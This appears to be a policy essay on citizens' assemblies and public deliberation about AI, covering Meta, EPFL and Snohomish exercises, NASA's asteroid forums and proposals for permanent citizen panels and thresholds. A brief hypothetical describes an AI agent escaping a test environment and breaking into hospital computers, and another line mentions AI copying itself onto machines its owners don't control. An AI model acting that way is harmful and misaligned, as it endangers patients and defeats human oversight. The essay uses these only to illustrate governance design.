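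Meta's next forum, in October 2024, moved on to AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), it asked how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. In November 2025, Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, consulted 503 people in India and the United States. The guiding questions listed in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Agents were new enough that participants were thinking a little ahead, but the questions were about product design, not signs that AI was about to change society.

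The Swiss assembly had more freedom. The AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out what they did:

- On the first day they learned how AI works and what resources it needs, and questioned two members of parliament.
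- On the second they heard more experts and collected the issues that mattered to them, which they sorted into eight clusters.
- On the third they reduced the clusters to five issues and gave each of them objectives.
- On the fourth they wrote and approved 20 proposals, with the text on a large screen so that everyone could check the changes.

The five issues were the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human products from AI products, and responsible use. The organisers didn't ask what AI might be able to do in five years or what would show that it was becoming dangerous. But in the survey they had sent out beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were that worried about jobs. Of these two concerns, only jobs became one of the five issues, although the members' opening statement does call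 for limits on AI that makes decisions by itself.

Some of the Swiss proposals would need an indicator to work. For example, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses would require a way to count the jobs lost to AI. The members didn't choose a measure, but a statistician could develop one from their proposal.

In 2026, Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held a civic assembly on the narrower question of how the county government should use AI. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says it had 40 members, while *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), from the local radio station KNKX, says 29. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* is consistent with both figures, reporting that the organisers selected 40 people, 32 came on the first day and 29 stayed to the end. Over three weekends in May and June, the members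 agreed on 35 recommendations, each with at least 80% support. They recommended, for example, that the county tell residents immediately when they are dealing with AI, and that an employee check any automated decision that harms a resident.

The Snohomish assembly wasn't asked about transformative AI either, but one group of its members proposed that the county should stop using any AI system that an audit finds to be wrong more than 15% of the time. Others wanted the limit closer to 5%. Neither figure suits every system, because a 15% error rate may be tolerable in a rough translation that somebody checks but not in advice to an emergency operator. Although members disagreed on the number, more than 95% of them then agreed that the county should classify systems by risk and audit them at a frequency that depends on the class.

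| Exercise | People | Subject | Future capabilities or warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVISTI, 2009 | About 175 | Desirable futures | The future, but no warning signs |
| NASA, 2014 | 186 | Asteroids and space missions | A future threat, with the odds supplied |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 | How chatbots should treat users | No |
| EPFL, 2025 | 40 | Issues the members chose | Not among their tasks |
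| Meta and partners, 2025 | 503 | How people should use AI agents | New products only |
| Snohomish, 2026 | 29 | The county's own use of AI | No, but members discussed an error threshold |

The AI exercises show what goes wrong when ordinary people discuss AI, and how well some of the usual remedies work. They provide no direct evidence about whether citizens can choose warning signs for transformative AI, because the organisers didn't ask participants to do this.

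### Who accepts the invitation

The people who attend a citizens' assembly are not a random sample, even when organisers choose addresses at random. In Switzerland, organisers sent 7,000 letters and received 734 completed questionnaires. Only 177 of those respondents, about 2.5% of the people invited, were willing and able to spend four days on the assembly. The EPFL AI Center thinks short deadlines and the technical subject discouraged some people.

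The volunteers had more education than the other respondents and were less often on the political right. To correct this, the organisers weighted the draw so that the final group would match targets for age, sex, education and politics. This worked fairly well for education. The share with a university-level degree was 44% among all respondents, 49% among volunteers and 37.5% in the assembly. It worked less well for politics. People who placed themselves at the right end of the political scale made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of the assembly.

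A weighted draw can only correct for characteristics that the organisers include in it. The Swiss questionnaire asked people how they felt about AI, and 37% were positive and 31% negative. But attitude to AI wasn't one of the targets, so the assembly could have had the right number of young people, women and graduates and still had too many people who were positive about AI. The organisers already had the answers, so adding this target would have taken almost no extra work.

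The Snohomish organisers posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand through social services and care providers, to reach people who might have no permanent address. To make it easier to take part, they paid each member $500 and provided childcare. The group included a teacher, a social worker, a retired engineer and a police officer in training, and some members had apparently never taken part in local politics. But eight of the 40 people selected were missing on the first day. If other places lose members at the same rate, organisers who need 40 people at the end would probably need to invite about 55.

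NASA's organisers recruited through an open call in newspapers, on social media and on the classified-ad site Craigslist, then chose participants to fill quotas. Only about one applicant in 20 was 65 or older, compared with nearly one in five residents. Targeted recruitment made the final groups similar to the population in most respects, although they still included few people who hadn't finished high school. The organisers also gave low priority to space enthusiasts, because NASA already knew their views and they might have dominated the discussions. An assembly on AI could likewise give low priority to AI professionals. But excluding them would also have a drawback. Snohomish admitted them, and at least one software engineer left with a broader view of AI's social effects.

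### Briefing people when the experts disagree

Someone has to tell the participants what is known, but experts disagree about AI. This was less of a problem when citizens deliberated on asteroids, though in the summer of 2014 scientists were divided over whether NASA's asteroid mission was worth doing at all.

The organisers gave all participants the same information while recognising that their interests differed. Participants sent questions to NASA's experts through a web page, and the answers appeared on a screen that every table could read. In one exercise, participants considered the options from the perspectives of NASA, private industry, other countries and a foundation that campaigns for asteroid defence. Farooque and Kessler report that participants mentioned twice as many plausible governance problems as the briefing material contained, so the briefing evidently didn't limit the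 discussion. But the experts in the room came from NASA, whose plans were under discussion, and the forums didn't cover the scientists' dispute about the mission.

NASA's scenarios suggest a better way to deal with disagreement about AI. The organisers could ask a panel of citizens what the government should do if the chance of extinction was 0.4%, 3% or 20%. Nobody would have to pretend that the experts agree. The panel can't settle whether the AI experts or the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were right about the risk, but its answers would remain useful when the forecasts changed.

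### Who picks the speakers

Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI centre that organised and partly funded the assembly, gave members their main introduction to AI. The members later called for lasting public funding of AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. On average, they left with a more favourable view of AI. They may well have reached the same conclusions after hearing other speakers, since universities were already the most trusted developers of AI in the survey. Even so, a university shouldn't give the main introduction when it wants to find out whether the public would fund its research.

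In Switzerland, a separate association, Demoscan, designed and ran the discussions to guard against bias. In the exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which suggests that they didn't feel pushed. Although participants can notice a biased speaker, they are unlikely to notice that a speaker they have never heard of is missing, so the rating is weaker evidence that the choice of speakers was balanced.

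Snohomish's speakers included academics, company leaders and a visiting former prime minister of Norway. The county executive kept county staff away to protect the independence of the process, so members had to write rules for people they couldn't question. They were surprised to learn from a list how many AI tools the county already used, including one that suggests questions to emergency operators. Several members complained about the staff's absence, and a councillor who had recommended sending IT staff agreed.

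This choice would be even harder for warning signs, because the people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies developing them. An assembly would miss important facts without them, but they are interested parties. A reasonable compromise would be to let company staff answer questions but not give the introductory talks, and to let members request more speakers after the first weekend. The organizers would have to plan for these requests, because the speakers would be needed a week or two later.

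### Questions and scenarios that steer the answer

Organisers can settle much of the outcome before participants arrive. The social scientists who prepared the NASA forums first drafted broad questions about the Asteroid Initiative. NASA's programme leaders took these as an attack on the mission, and the project nearly collapsed. The two sides repaired their relationship by jointly holding a practice forum on protecting a Boston church from rising seas. The real forums covered how to capture an asteroid, not whether to do it. So the 76% for Option B is weak evidence of whether participants would have spent the money on either option.

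Small changes in the order of topics can also change people's answers. When NASA's participants first discussed who should lead the defence against asteroids, the emphasis was on cost, and they preferred an international partnership led by the United States. After they had spent an hour and a half considering imagined impacts, the most popular answer was an international consortium that included NASA. Both answers may have been sincere, but an organiser who asked only once would not have known that the answer depended on what people had just discussed.

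Snohomish used theatre. In one scene, a member played a caller reporting a heart attack to an automated operator that failed to recognise how serious it was. In another, a worried resident confronted a politician about data centres. The scenes probably helped people imagine being affected by AI, and members wrote recommendations based on what they had experienced. But neither scene KNKX describes shows AI working well, and the county's real emergency calls still went to people. A fairer set of scenes would include one in which every human operator is busy and the automated one answers at once.

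Some members also found the question too narrow. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, wanted more time for the environmental effects of data centres and felt that the facilitators were dismissive. In *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, Sanford (2026) quotes the organisers as saying that the group had to concentrate on the question the council wanted answered. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators printed them as an appendix.

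An appendix like this would be useful in a search for warning signs, because the 80% rule shuts out ideas that only a few people support. With 29 members, six votes against a proposal were enough to stop it. One proposal, that the county should use AI as a tool for its employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job, got 79%. That would be 23 votes, one short of the number required. A high threshold makes sense when a council wants rules that most residents will accept, but a few supporters should be enough to put something on a list of things to watch. Snohomish softened its rule by publishing the proposals that received between 50% and 80% as having "broad support".

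An open agenda solves part of this problem, but it can leave out remote dangers. The Swiss members chose their own issues, and uncontrollable AI dropped out, although most survey respondents had worried about it. Members may have decided that other issues were more pressing. The talks may also have influenced them, because they were mainly about how AI works, Swiss projects, data security and regulation, and people find it easier to write proposals about matters they have just heard explained. Organisers who want members' views on remote dangers will have to put at least one on the programme.

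### Making a remote risk concrete

Participants in NASA's deliberation began the day in a planetarium, where one of them, David Gamez, remembers music from the film *Armageddon* and an "electric" atmosphere. His table later discussed a hypothetical asteroid that would do trillions of dollars of damage. Everyone else quickly wanted to blow it up. Gamez worried about nuclear fallout, but the others persuaded him with some friendly teasing.

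People are unlikely to think hard about a danger they can't picture, so some drama was probably necessary. Interest and knowledge rose over the day, according to Tomblin and colleagues, and more people came than the organisers had planned to seat. But music from a film in which nuclear weapons save the world wasn't a neutral way to prepare people to vote on those weapons.

The scenarios did more to keep the discussion sober. They gave the probability and date of impact and the asteroid's size, and changed these one after another, so participants had to say when a drastic response would stop being justified. Support for the slowest method, a spacecraft whose gravity gradually pulls the asteroid off course, was highest when there were at least 20 years left. Many people wouldn't choose the nuclear option unless a severe impact was likely. These distinctions suggest that participants weren't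 just choosing the most powerful weapon out of fear.

A scenario about AI could work the same way. Suppose a regional government learns that AI can now do 40 hours of office work without supervision. In one version, clerical jobs begin to disappear within a year. In another, little changes, and the government has spent its training budget on people who kept their jobs. Members who discuss only the first version will tend to forget that false alarms also harm people.

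### What it costs

NASA's organisers had told the agency that a pilot would cost less than $200,000. With 186 participants, that is at most about $1,075 per person for one day of discussion, including a year of preparation and analysis. Each participant received $100. Participants in Snohomish received $500 for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour, and five foundations paid for the process. EPFL shared its costs with another foundation. If assemblies depend on donors, the donors also decide which subjects get an assembly, and a county that wants to repeat one has to ask them again.

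Holding the discussion online is the obvious way to save money, and NASA's organisers tried it alongside the two forums. More than 300 people registered on the project's website, 70 signed up for the online deliberation and 32 took part. The organisers passed the results on to NASA but considered them too limited to analyse in their report. Meta's forums show that companies can recruit many more people when they put enough effort into it, although a company with billions of users is not a typical organiser.

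Much of the expense is in preparation. Once somebody has made and tested a briefing, films and scenarios about AI, a second city could use them for the cost of a room, meals, facilitators and payments to participants. This would also produce a useful second set of results.

### What happened to the recommendations

NASA's forums probably influenced a decision because the agency had one to make. Its leaders asked the organisers to bring the forums forward to November 2014. The second forum ended on 15 November, and the organisers delivered an interim report on Option A and Option B by 1 December and the complete report the following August. Anyone planning a panel on AI could also report first on the question that a decision-maker is waiting to settle, whether or not such a process can keep pace with AI in general.

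NASA cancelled the Asteroid Initiative in 2017 and held no more forums of this kind. Kessler thinks the earlier forums depended on a budget, senior support and an official whose job allowed some risk-taking. Other American agencies have paid for larger exercises, but Farooque says the agencies haven't used them to make decisions about their programmes.

Snohomish's council tried to keep the assembly's results from being neglected by passing a resolution in 2025 that supported the assembly, and it agreed to receive the results formally. Members presented their report on 8 July 2026, and Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the council recognised their work. This recognition commits the council to very little. Jared Mead, one of the councillors behind the project, expected the council to adopt only some of the recommendations, but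 said it would be a disappointment to file them away. The assembly's members recommended a permanent board of technical experts, residents and county employees to classify AI systems by risk and deal with new problems.

The Swiss assembly was given no such promise. EPFL describes the proposals as a working basis for academic and political debate. Several are addressed to the federal government, which hadn't asked for them and is free to ignore them.

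### Missing comparison groups

Participants in Meta's 2023 forum rated it 8 out of 10 or higher in every country, the Swiss members gave their final report 10.4 out of 11, and Tomblin and colleagues describe NASA's participants as highly satisfied. High satisfaction is weak evidence that deliberation works, because people who give up a weekend and enjoy the company usually rate the event highly, whatever the quality of their conclusions.

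These reports also came from people with an interest in good results. EPFL evaluated its own assembly, and the Stanford lab that helped to run Meta's forum wrote the analysis. Tomblin, Pirtle and colleagues (2017), a journal article on the NASA forums, has 13 authors, eight from the organising team and five from NASA. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* names the evaluator as FIDE North America, which also advised on the design. The outside coverage is not entirely independent either. The KNKX reporter whose articles helped to prompt the assembly also spoke to its members, and Barrett and Greene's article had support from a company whose chief executive was one of the speakers.

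The figures could still be accurate, and the organisers reported some awkward facts, such as the failed online forum, but these concerns make comparison groups more important. If members change their minds over two weeks, a comparison group that didn't attend shows whether the news would have changed them anyway. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on automated decisions, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compares their answers with those of control groups. The subject was again rules for existing systems, but the design would work just as well for warning signs.

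The Swiss assembly had 177 volunteers for 40 places, so the organisers could easily have used the other 137 people as a comparison group. If they had sent all 177 the same questionnaire before and after the assembly, and adjusted for the volunteers' unequal chances of being drawn, they could have separated the effect of the four days from that of everything else that happened that month.

Organisers have to repeat an assembly to learn whether another would reach the same conclusions, because a comparison group wouldn't show this. Among these cases, NASA's forums are the best example. People in Boston and Phoenix received the same briefing and answered the same questions a week apart, but 91% voted for Option B in Boston and 62% did in Phoenix. Differences between individual voters can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but people who had spent the day at one table had probably influenced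 one another, and a few persuasive speakers may account for much of the gap. If NASA had held only the Boston forum, it would have concluded that the public was nearly unanimous. Snohomish and EPFL each held one assembly, so nobody knows what a second group of their residents would have said.

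## Proposals for a permanent citizens' role

Most of these exercises were temporary, but since 2024 researchers and campaigners have proposed ways to give the public a lasting role in decisions about AI. Few of the proposals mention warning signs, so we have to infer which of the six tasks each one would give to citizens: choosing outcomes, proposing indicators, estimating likelihood, setting thresholds, judging whether AI has crossed them, or deciding the response.

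### A witness that rivals could trust

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that AI development should slow down, but neither company wants to slow down alone. The United States and China are in a similar position. According to Landemore and Tang, the main argument American companies and officials make against binding rules is that China would win, so ending the race between the countries would also remove the companies' best excuse.

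They compare both races to the stag hunt in a parable by Rousseau. Catching a stag takes every hunter and would feed them all for days. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter goes after it only when he doubts the others. In the AI race, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country gains by racing on.

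Some invented payoffs for a company with one rival show how this works:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down is worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. It should slow down if *q* is above two-thirds. Nobody has to force it to, but it needs evidence that its rival is likely to slow down too. Landemore and Tang think getting that evidence takes both verification and a witness whom all sides believe.

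Evaluators with access to the companies' systems can do the verification, but a rival wouldn't trust them as the witness while the companies choose them and set the thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments. The assembly would act as a witness by judging whether companies had kept to an agreed pace. Landemore and Tang also want it to set that pace, which would let it set the threshold and decide much of the response.

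The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 3*q* + 2, which is more than 4*q* whatever the rival does, and no witness could help. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, as the median superforecaster did in 2022, may not agree. So people who disagree about the danger may also disagree about whether they are in a stag hunt.

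It is also harder to trust a larger group of companies to slow down. If a company has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do so is only 59%, below the two-thirds the company needs.

An assembly would not have to rely on the companies' claims, but its members couldn't inspect a data centre themselves. They would need evaluators whom a rival also trusted. The assembly would therefore add most if it chose the evaluators and they reported to it. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's sites without involving neutral citizens. AI companies would be less willing to admit a rival's inspectors, who could learn how to copy the technology, so a neutral body has an advantage. But experts appointed by both sides might be neutral enough.

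### A consultation in three tiers

A month earlier, Landemore had proposed a wider consultation on what AI is for. Ideally it would take place in person and end in a global assembly, the plan that Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had put forward. She now fears there may not be time, so she suggests three tiers that work at different speeds:

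- **An AI-run consultation, within months.** Chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models then draft a statement that also records where regions disagree.
- **An online deliberation.** Participants talk to one another, with AI as the facilitator, and correct or replace parts of the draft. Meta tried something similar in 2022, when nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality.
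- **Assemblies in every country, over several years.** These would be combined with referendums where possible. A global assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

Landemore's proposal would let citizens choose which outcomes matter and set some general limits. Landemore doesn't ask them for indicators or thresholds, but a list of things AI must never do is a good starting point for finding them. If most people said that AI must never copy itself onto computers its owners don't control, experts could look for the abilities it would need to do that.

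Landemore wants AI companies to run the first tier because nobody else can reach so many people. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million. She accepts that this leaves many people out, but points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them without starting again. That correction took more than 130 years in the United States, so the comparison isn't reassuring for a text that should guide decisions soon.

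She also suggests using a team of AI models, because their disagreements would leave a record that people could check. A few companies would still control the models, so her later objection to evaluators the companies hire also applies here. A rival government has little reason to trust an American company's summary of world opinion.

No court could enforce the finished text. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners cited it. She expects that a country that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and chip supplies. That threat would work only if the countries and companies that control the chips joined first.

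### Values beforehand, review afterwards

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) proposes a narrower role. Under the essay's proposal, an assembly could state what a society values and how much risk it will accept. After an incident, it could also review whether institutions acted legitimately. The assembly would not diagnose the incident, because diagnosis takes speed and specialised knowledge, and spreading the details could be dangerous. In an emergency, officials would choose the response within limits that an assembly had already set.

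Suppose an AI agent escapes a company's test environment and starts breaking into hospital computers. Officials have hours to act. A citizens' assembly that met the year before might have allowed them to shut the model down for up to 14 days, but not to cut off a whole region's internet. Engineers would find out what happened, and assembly members would later examine whether officials had stayed within these limits.

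In terms of the six tasks, citizens would choose outcomes, say how cautious a threshold should be and set limits on the response. Experts would judge whether AI had crossed the threshold. The later review isn't one of the six tasks, but it would give officials a reason to take the limits seriously.

Nobody can foresee every incident, so it would be better for members to limit what a response may do to people, such as how long it may last and who can appeal, than to list the events that might trigger it. The review would be harder to protect, because if the company can withhold the logs, members can judge only what officials and the company choose to tell them.

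### Options for the United Nations

Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for a public say in how institutions use data and AI, offered several designs in a 2024 paper on global deliberation. Davies (2024), in *OpenGovHub discussion*, presented them as five practical proposals:

1. Citizens review AI summits and scientific reports.
2. An independent global assembly deliberates on AI.
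3. Local groups around the world hold their own dialogues.
4. Organisers use technology to collect and combine many people's views.
5. Organisers of other citizens' deliberations add AI to their agenda.

Some of these proposals have small precedents. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) describes a People's Panel that followed the British AI Safety Summit in 2023. Over four days, its members watched webcasts, questioned experts who had been at the summit and wrote recommendations. A similar panel could ask why a scientific report barely mentions a danger that panel members have already encountered. This would help choose which outcomes to watch for, although the report's writers would decide how to respond.

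Local dialogues may be better at suggesting indicators. In 2025 the British Department for Education commissioned materials for teachers to lead class discussions. Over six weeks, more than 1,000 pupils took part and stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers. According to Davies, whose organisation worked on the project, this led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. A ministry could turn this concern into an indicator by tracking how many hours a week pupils spend with a teacher.

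Connected by Data is also the interim secretariat of Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. The campaign wants international bodies to create "docking points", which *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies) describes as space to hear and consider the results of public deliberations. Its main target is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. More than 2,000 people attended the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026, *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*).

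Before that meeting, Davies and colleagues asked the organisers to:

- have the UN's scientific panel address gaps in the evidence on public attitudes
- invite assemblies around the world to discuss chosen questions and report to the 2027 meeting
- include affected communities when reviewing whether governments and companies keep their commitments
- report back on how the public's contributions had changed the discussion

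The longer-term proposal is a transnational civic assembly with a regular place on the agenda. These proposals would give citizens a part in choosing outcomes and checking some results. Patients, for example, can say whether a clinic kept its promise that a doctor would see them. They can't tell whether a new model has passed a test for automated research, and a yearly meeting would be too slow for that task.

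### Public buy-in as a condition

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until there is both a broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". This would give the public something close to a veto over lifting the ban, though scientists would judge whether development is safe.

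The statement doesn't define buy-in. Polls would be the quickest way to measure it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites one in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In another, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. So most Americans don't support the present race, but the polls are weak evidence of how they would vote on a specific plan to build superintelligence that scientists had called safe.

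Whether the ban can be lifted also depends on whose buy-in counts. If two-thirds of people in every country had to agree, one small country could keep the ban in place for ever. If only the world total counted, India and China would together have more than a third of the votes. An assembly could choose the rule, and it should do so well before anybody asks to lift the ban, so that a company that wants to go ahead can't pick whichever measure looks most favourable.

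### How far AI moves during a process

If a measure doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of

$$2^{T/d}$$

during a process that takes *T* months. With *d* = 4 and *T* = 9, that is about 4.8.

The result is similar for a real assembly, France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met for seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. It took 261 days from the first session to the last, partly because of the pandemic. At METR's doubling time of 129 days, the time horizon would grow 4.1-fold over that period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's January estimate as 131 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161, which would mean growth of between 3.1-fold and 5.4-fold. The last column of the table uses the slower trend from 2019 to 2025, a doubling every 196 days.

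| Process | Length | Growth at 129 days per doubling | Growth at 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI | 4 days | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| British schools dialogue | 6 weeks | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| French climate convention | 261 days | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| A two-year term on a standing panel | 730 days | 50 | 13 |

The lengths leave out the months of fundraising and recruitment beforehand and the wait for a decision afterwards, so the real delay is longer.

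The newest models may also be progressing faster or slower than these figures suggest. METR's fitting rule leaves out models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), and the early version of Claude Mythos Preview already exceeded that limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that humans were timed on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Fithian's analysis also implies that a horizon four times as long doesn't mean AI is four times as capable.

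Even so, a briefing on what AI can do would be badly out of date by the end of a process as long as the French one. The members' views on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed warning sign would probably change more slowly.

### Keeping a panel ready

One remedy is to recruit and teach people before they are needed. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes an American council of 100 people, representative of the country, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions (documents that set out how an AI model should behave) from a pool that comes partly from AI companies. They wouldn't write any themselves, so they could only choose among sets of values that other people had put forward.

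The same structure could serve for warning signs. If a trained panel took two weeks to meet and reach a decision, the time horizon would grow by about 8% over that period. But if the 80% horizon was about three hours when a member joined, it would be around 155 hours, almost a month of full-time work, by the end of their two-year term. Members would therefore need new briefings several times a year. Replacing a quarter of the panel every six months would also help, because the panel would always have some experienced members and some who hadn't yet got used to the experts' way of seeing things.

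### Setting the threshold in advance

A panel can also agree beforehand on what will trigger a response, so that nobody has to wait for it to meet. The threshold then has to be low enough to leave time for the response. If the worrying level is *L* and preparations take *T* months, the threshold should be at

$$\frac{L}{2^{T/d}}$$

For the 40-hour warning sign from the first section, the threshold should be 9.8 hours if preparations took as long as the French convention, with 7.4 hours at the fast end of the confidence interval and 13 at the slow end. The 20-hour threshold in the earlier example would leave only one doubling, or a little over four months.

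The trigger depends on measurements that may be missing. METR warns that it may not have figures for some time after a model's release and may skip some models. The rule therefore has to say what happens without them. For example, it could treat a new model as above the threshold after 30 days unless someone has tested it and found that it is below.

The panel also has to choose between METR's best estimate and the top of its confidence interval. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the top was still 2.3 times the estimate after METR's January update, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the current pace. The choice again depends on whether people would rather risk a false alarm or a missed warning sign.

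An old threshold may also stop making sense, for instance if AI starts to automate research without doing well on long software tasks. Members could give each threshold an expiry date or, better still, review it whenever the indicator has doubled twice, so that reviews become more frequent if AI progress speeds up.

### How much power citizens would get

Even a fast panel could be used to win approval for decisions that others have already made. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* makes the related criticism that OpenAI's plan to fund public deliberation would focus discussion on questions that AI companies had "tended to see as a massive pain in the arse". A company could give an awkward political question to a group of citizens, who would then share the blame, and still decide alone when to release a model.

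One way to test an offer of a permanent role is to ask what would happen if the citizens said no. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) provides a scale for this, the Democracy Levels, which shows how much power over a particular kind of decision has passed from an authority, such as a company or regulator, to a democratic process.

| Level | What the citizens' process does |
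|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice, when the authority asks and on the question it chooses |
| 2 | Writes a full decision that takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it by rules set beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition is met |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes |

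Meta's community forums are at level 1. Anthropic's 2023 experiment with public principles was arguably at level 1 too, although one clause from it went into the training of a released model. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, reaches level 4 for those rulings but only level 1 for its policy advice, and it wasn't designed to represent the public. The ratings are not favorable to Meta, even though the paper's contributors include Meta researchers as well as people who run deliberations professionally.

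On this scale, the proposals look like this:

| Proposal | Tasks for citizens | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Global assembly as a witness | Threshold, judging and response | Level 3 if companies and governments agree to obey it |
| Three-tier consultation | Outcomes and general limits | Level 1 |
| Values, limits and review | Outcomes, caution of the threshold, limits on the response | Level 3 for the limits, or officials could ignore them |
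| Citizens' Track | Outcomes and checking commitments | Level 1 |
| Council that chooses constitutions | Choosing between sets of values | Level 2 or 3, depending on who can overrule it |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Consent to lifting the ban | A veto, but with no process for using it |

The scale has no level for an advisory panel that meets automatically, and this gap matters for warning signs. Citizens can trigger a question or receive one automatically only from level 4 upwards, where their decisions are also binding. But a law could require an advisory panel to meet whenever a model crosses a threshold. The company couldn't avoid the panel's advice by not asking for it, and would have to explain in public why it had rejected the advice. Such a panel could be more useful than a binding vote on a question the company had picked.

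Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving a citizens' process more power is not always better, because a badly informed or unrepresentative process could bind people to a poor decision. They see a stronger moral case for handing over a decision when it affects outsiders who can't reasonably opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the process. One of their examples is deciding the safety thresholds a model must meet before release.

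The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the whole focus on random selection and deliberation, and argues that researchers should pay more attention to lasting publics and how these shape what people do together. A trade union, for instance, still exists after a panel has gone home, and can keep pressing an employer who ignores the panel's report. A panel's recommendations would probably have more effect if organisations like this took them up.

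### Who would convene and pay

An AI company can start a citizens' process quickly, but it has a stake in what the citizens conclude. Governments can pass laws and provide money, although two of them are leading the AI race. Landemore wants the UN to convene the final global assembly so that the companies don't end up owning a process they started. Davies expects that organisers would find it easier to raise money if the UN dialogue clearly promised to use the results.

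Austin describes what can go wrong when companies both fund and run their own oversight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a standards body modeled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises the brokers' body, but nobody would supervise the AI companies' version. A citizens' panel that depended on yearly donations from the same companies would be just as exposed to pressure from them. A safer arrangement would be a fee, set by law for every large developer and paid into a fund that the companies can't withdraw from when they dislike a decision.

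Some of the organisations that campaign for assemblies also have a financial interest, because they run assemblies and would receive part of the money. They know how to do the work, but someone else should decide whether it was worth paying for.

### People in authoritarian states

People in countries with little political freedom can take part in some deliberations. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that one of Meta's forums on AI agents included representative samples from Saudi Arabia and Turkey, and that participants from each country met separately. But they discussed how they wanted a product to behave, and it would be much riskier for them to discuss whether their own government should give up a lead in AI or stop using it to watch them.

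Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hope that a permanent assembly could counter national rivalry. If organisers drew 100 members from the world's population, about 17 would live in China and four in the United States. Secret ballots would hide how the Chinese members voted, but not what they said in the discussion. If Beijing refused to let them come, organisers could invite Chinese people living abroad, but those members wouldn't represent people in China, and Beijing would have no reason to trust the result. This is a serious problem for Landemore and Tang, because their witness is useful only if both governments believe it.

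### Capture by companies and campaigners

A lottery makes it hard to influence members in advance, since nobody knows who they will be. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* presents random selection as a protection against capture for this reason. The protection is weaker for a standing panel, because lobbyists have two years after the draw to get to know the same 100 people. Short terms, a public record of meetings and a ban on gifts would help. Keeping companies out of the teaching would also help, but under the proposal for an American council, experts from government and industry would compile the training materials.

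An open consultation has the opposite weakness, because anyone can organise supporters to answer. In a consultation of 200 million people, a campaign that brings in 10,000 would hardly change the total. But Landemore wants results by region. If those 10,000 were among 50,000 participants in one region, they could turn an even split into a 60% majority. The consultation's organisers could check the result by putting the same questions to a random sample from that region.

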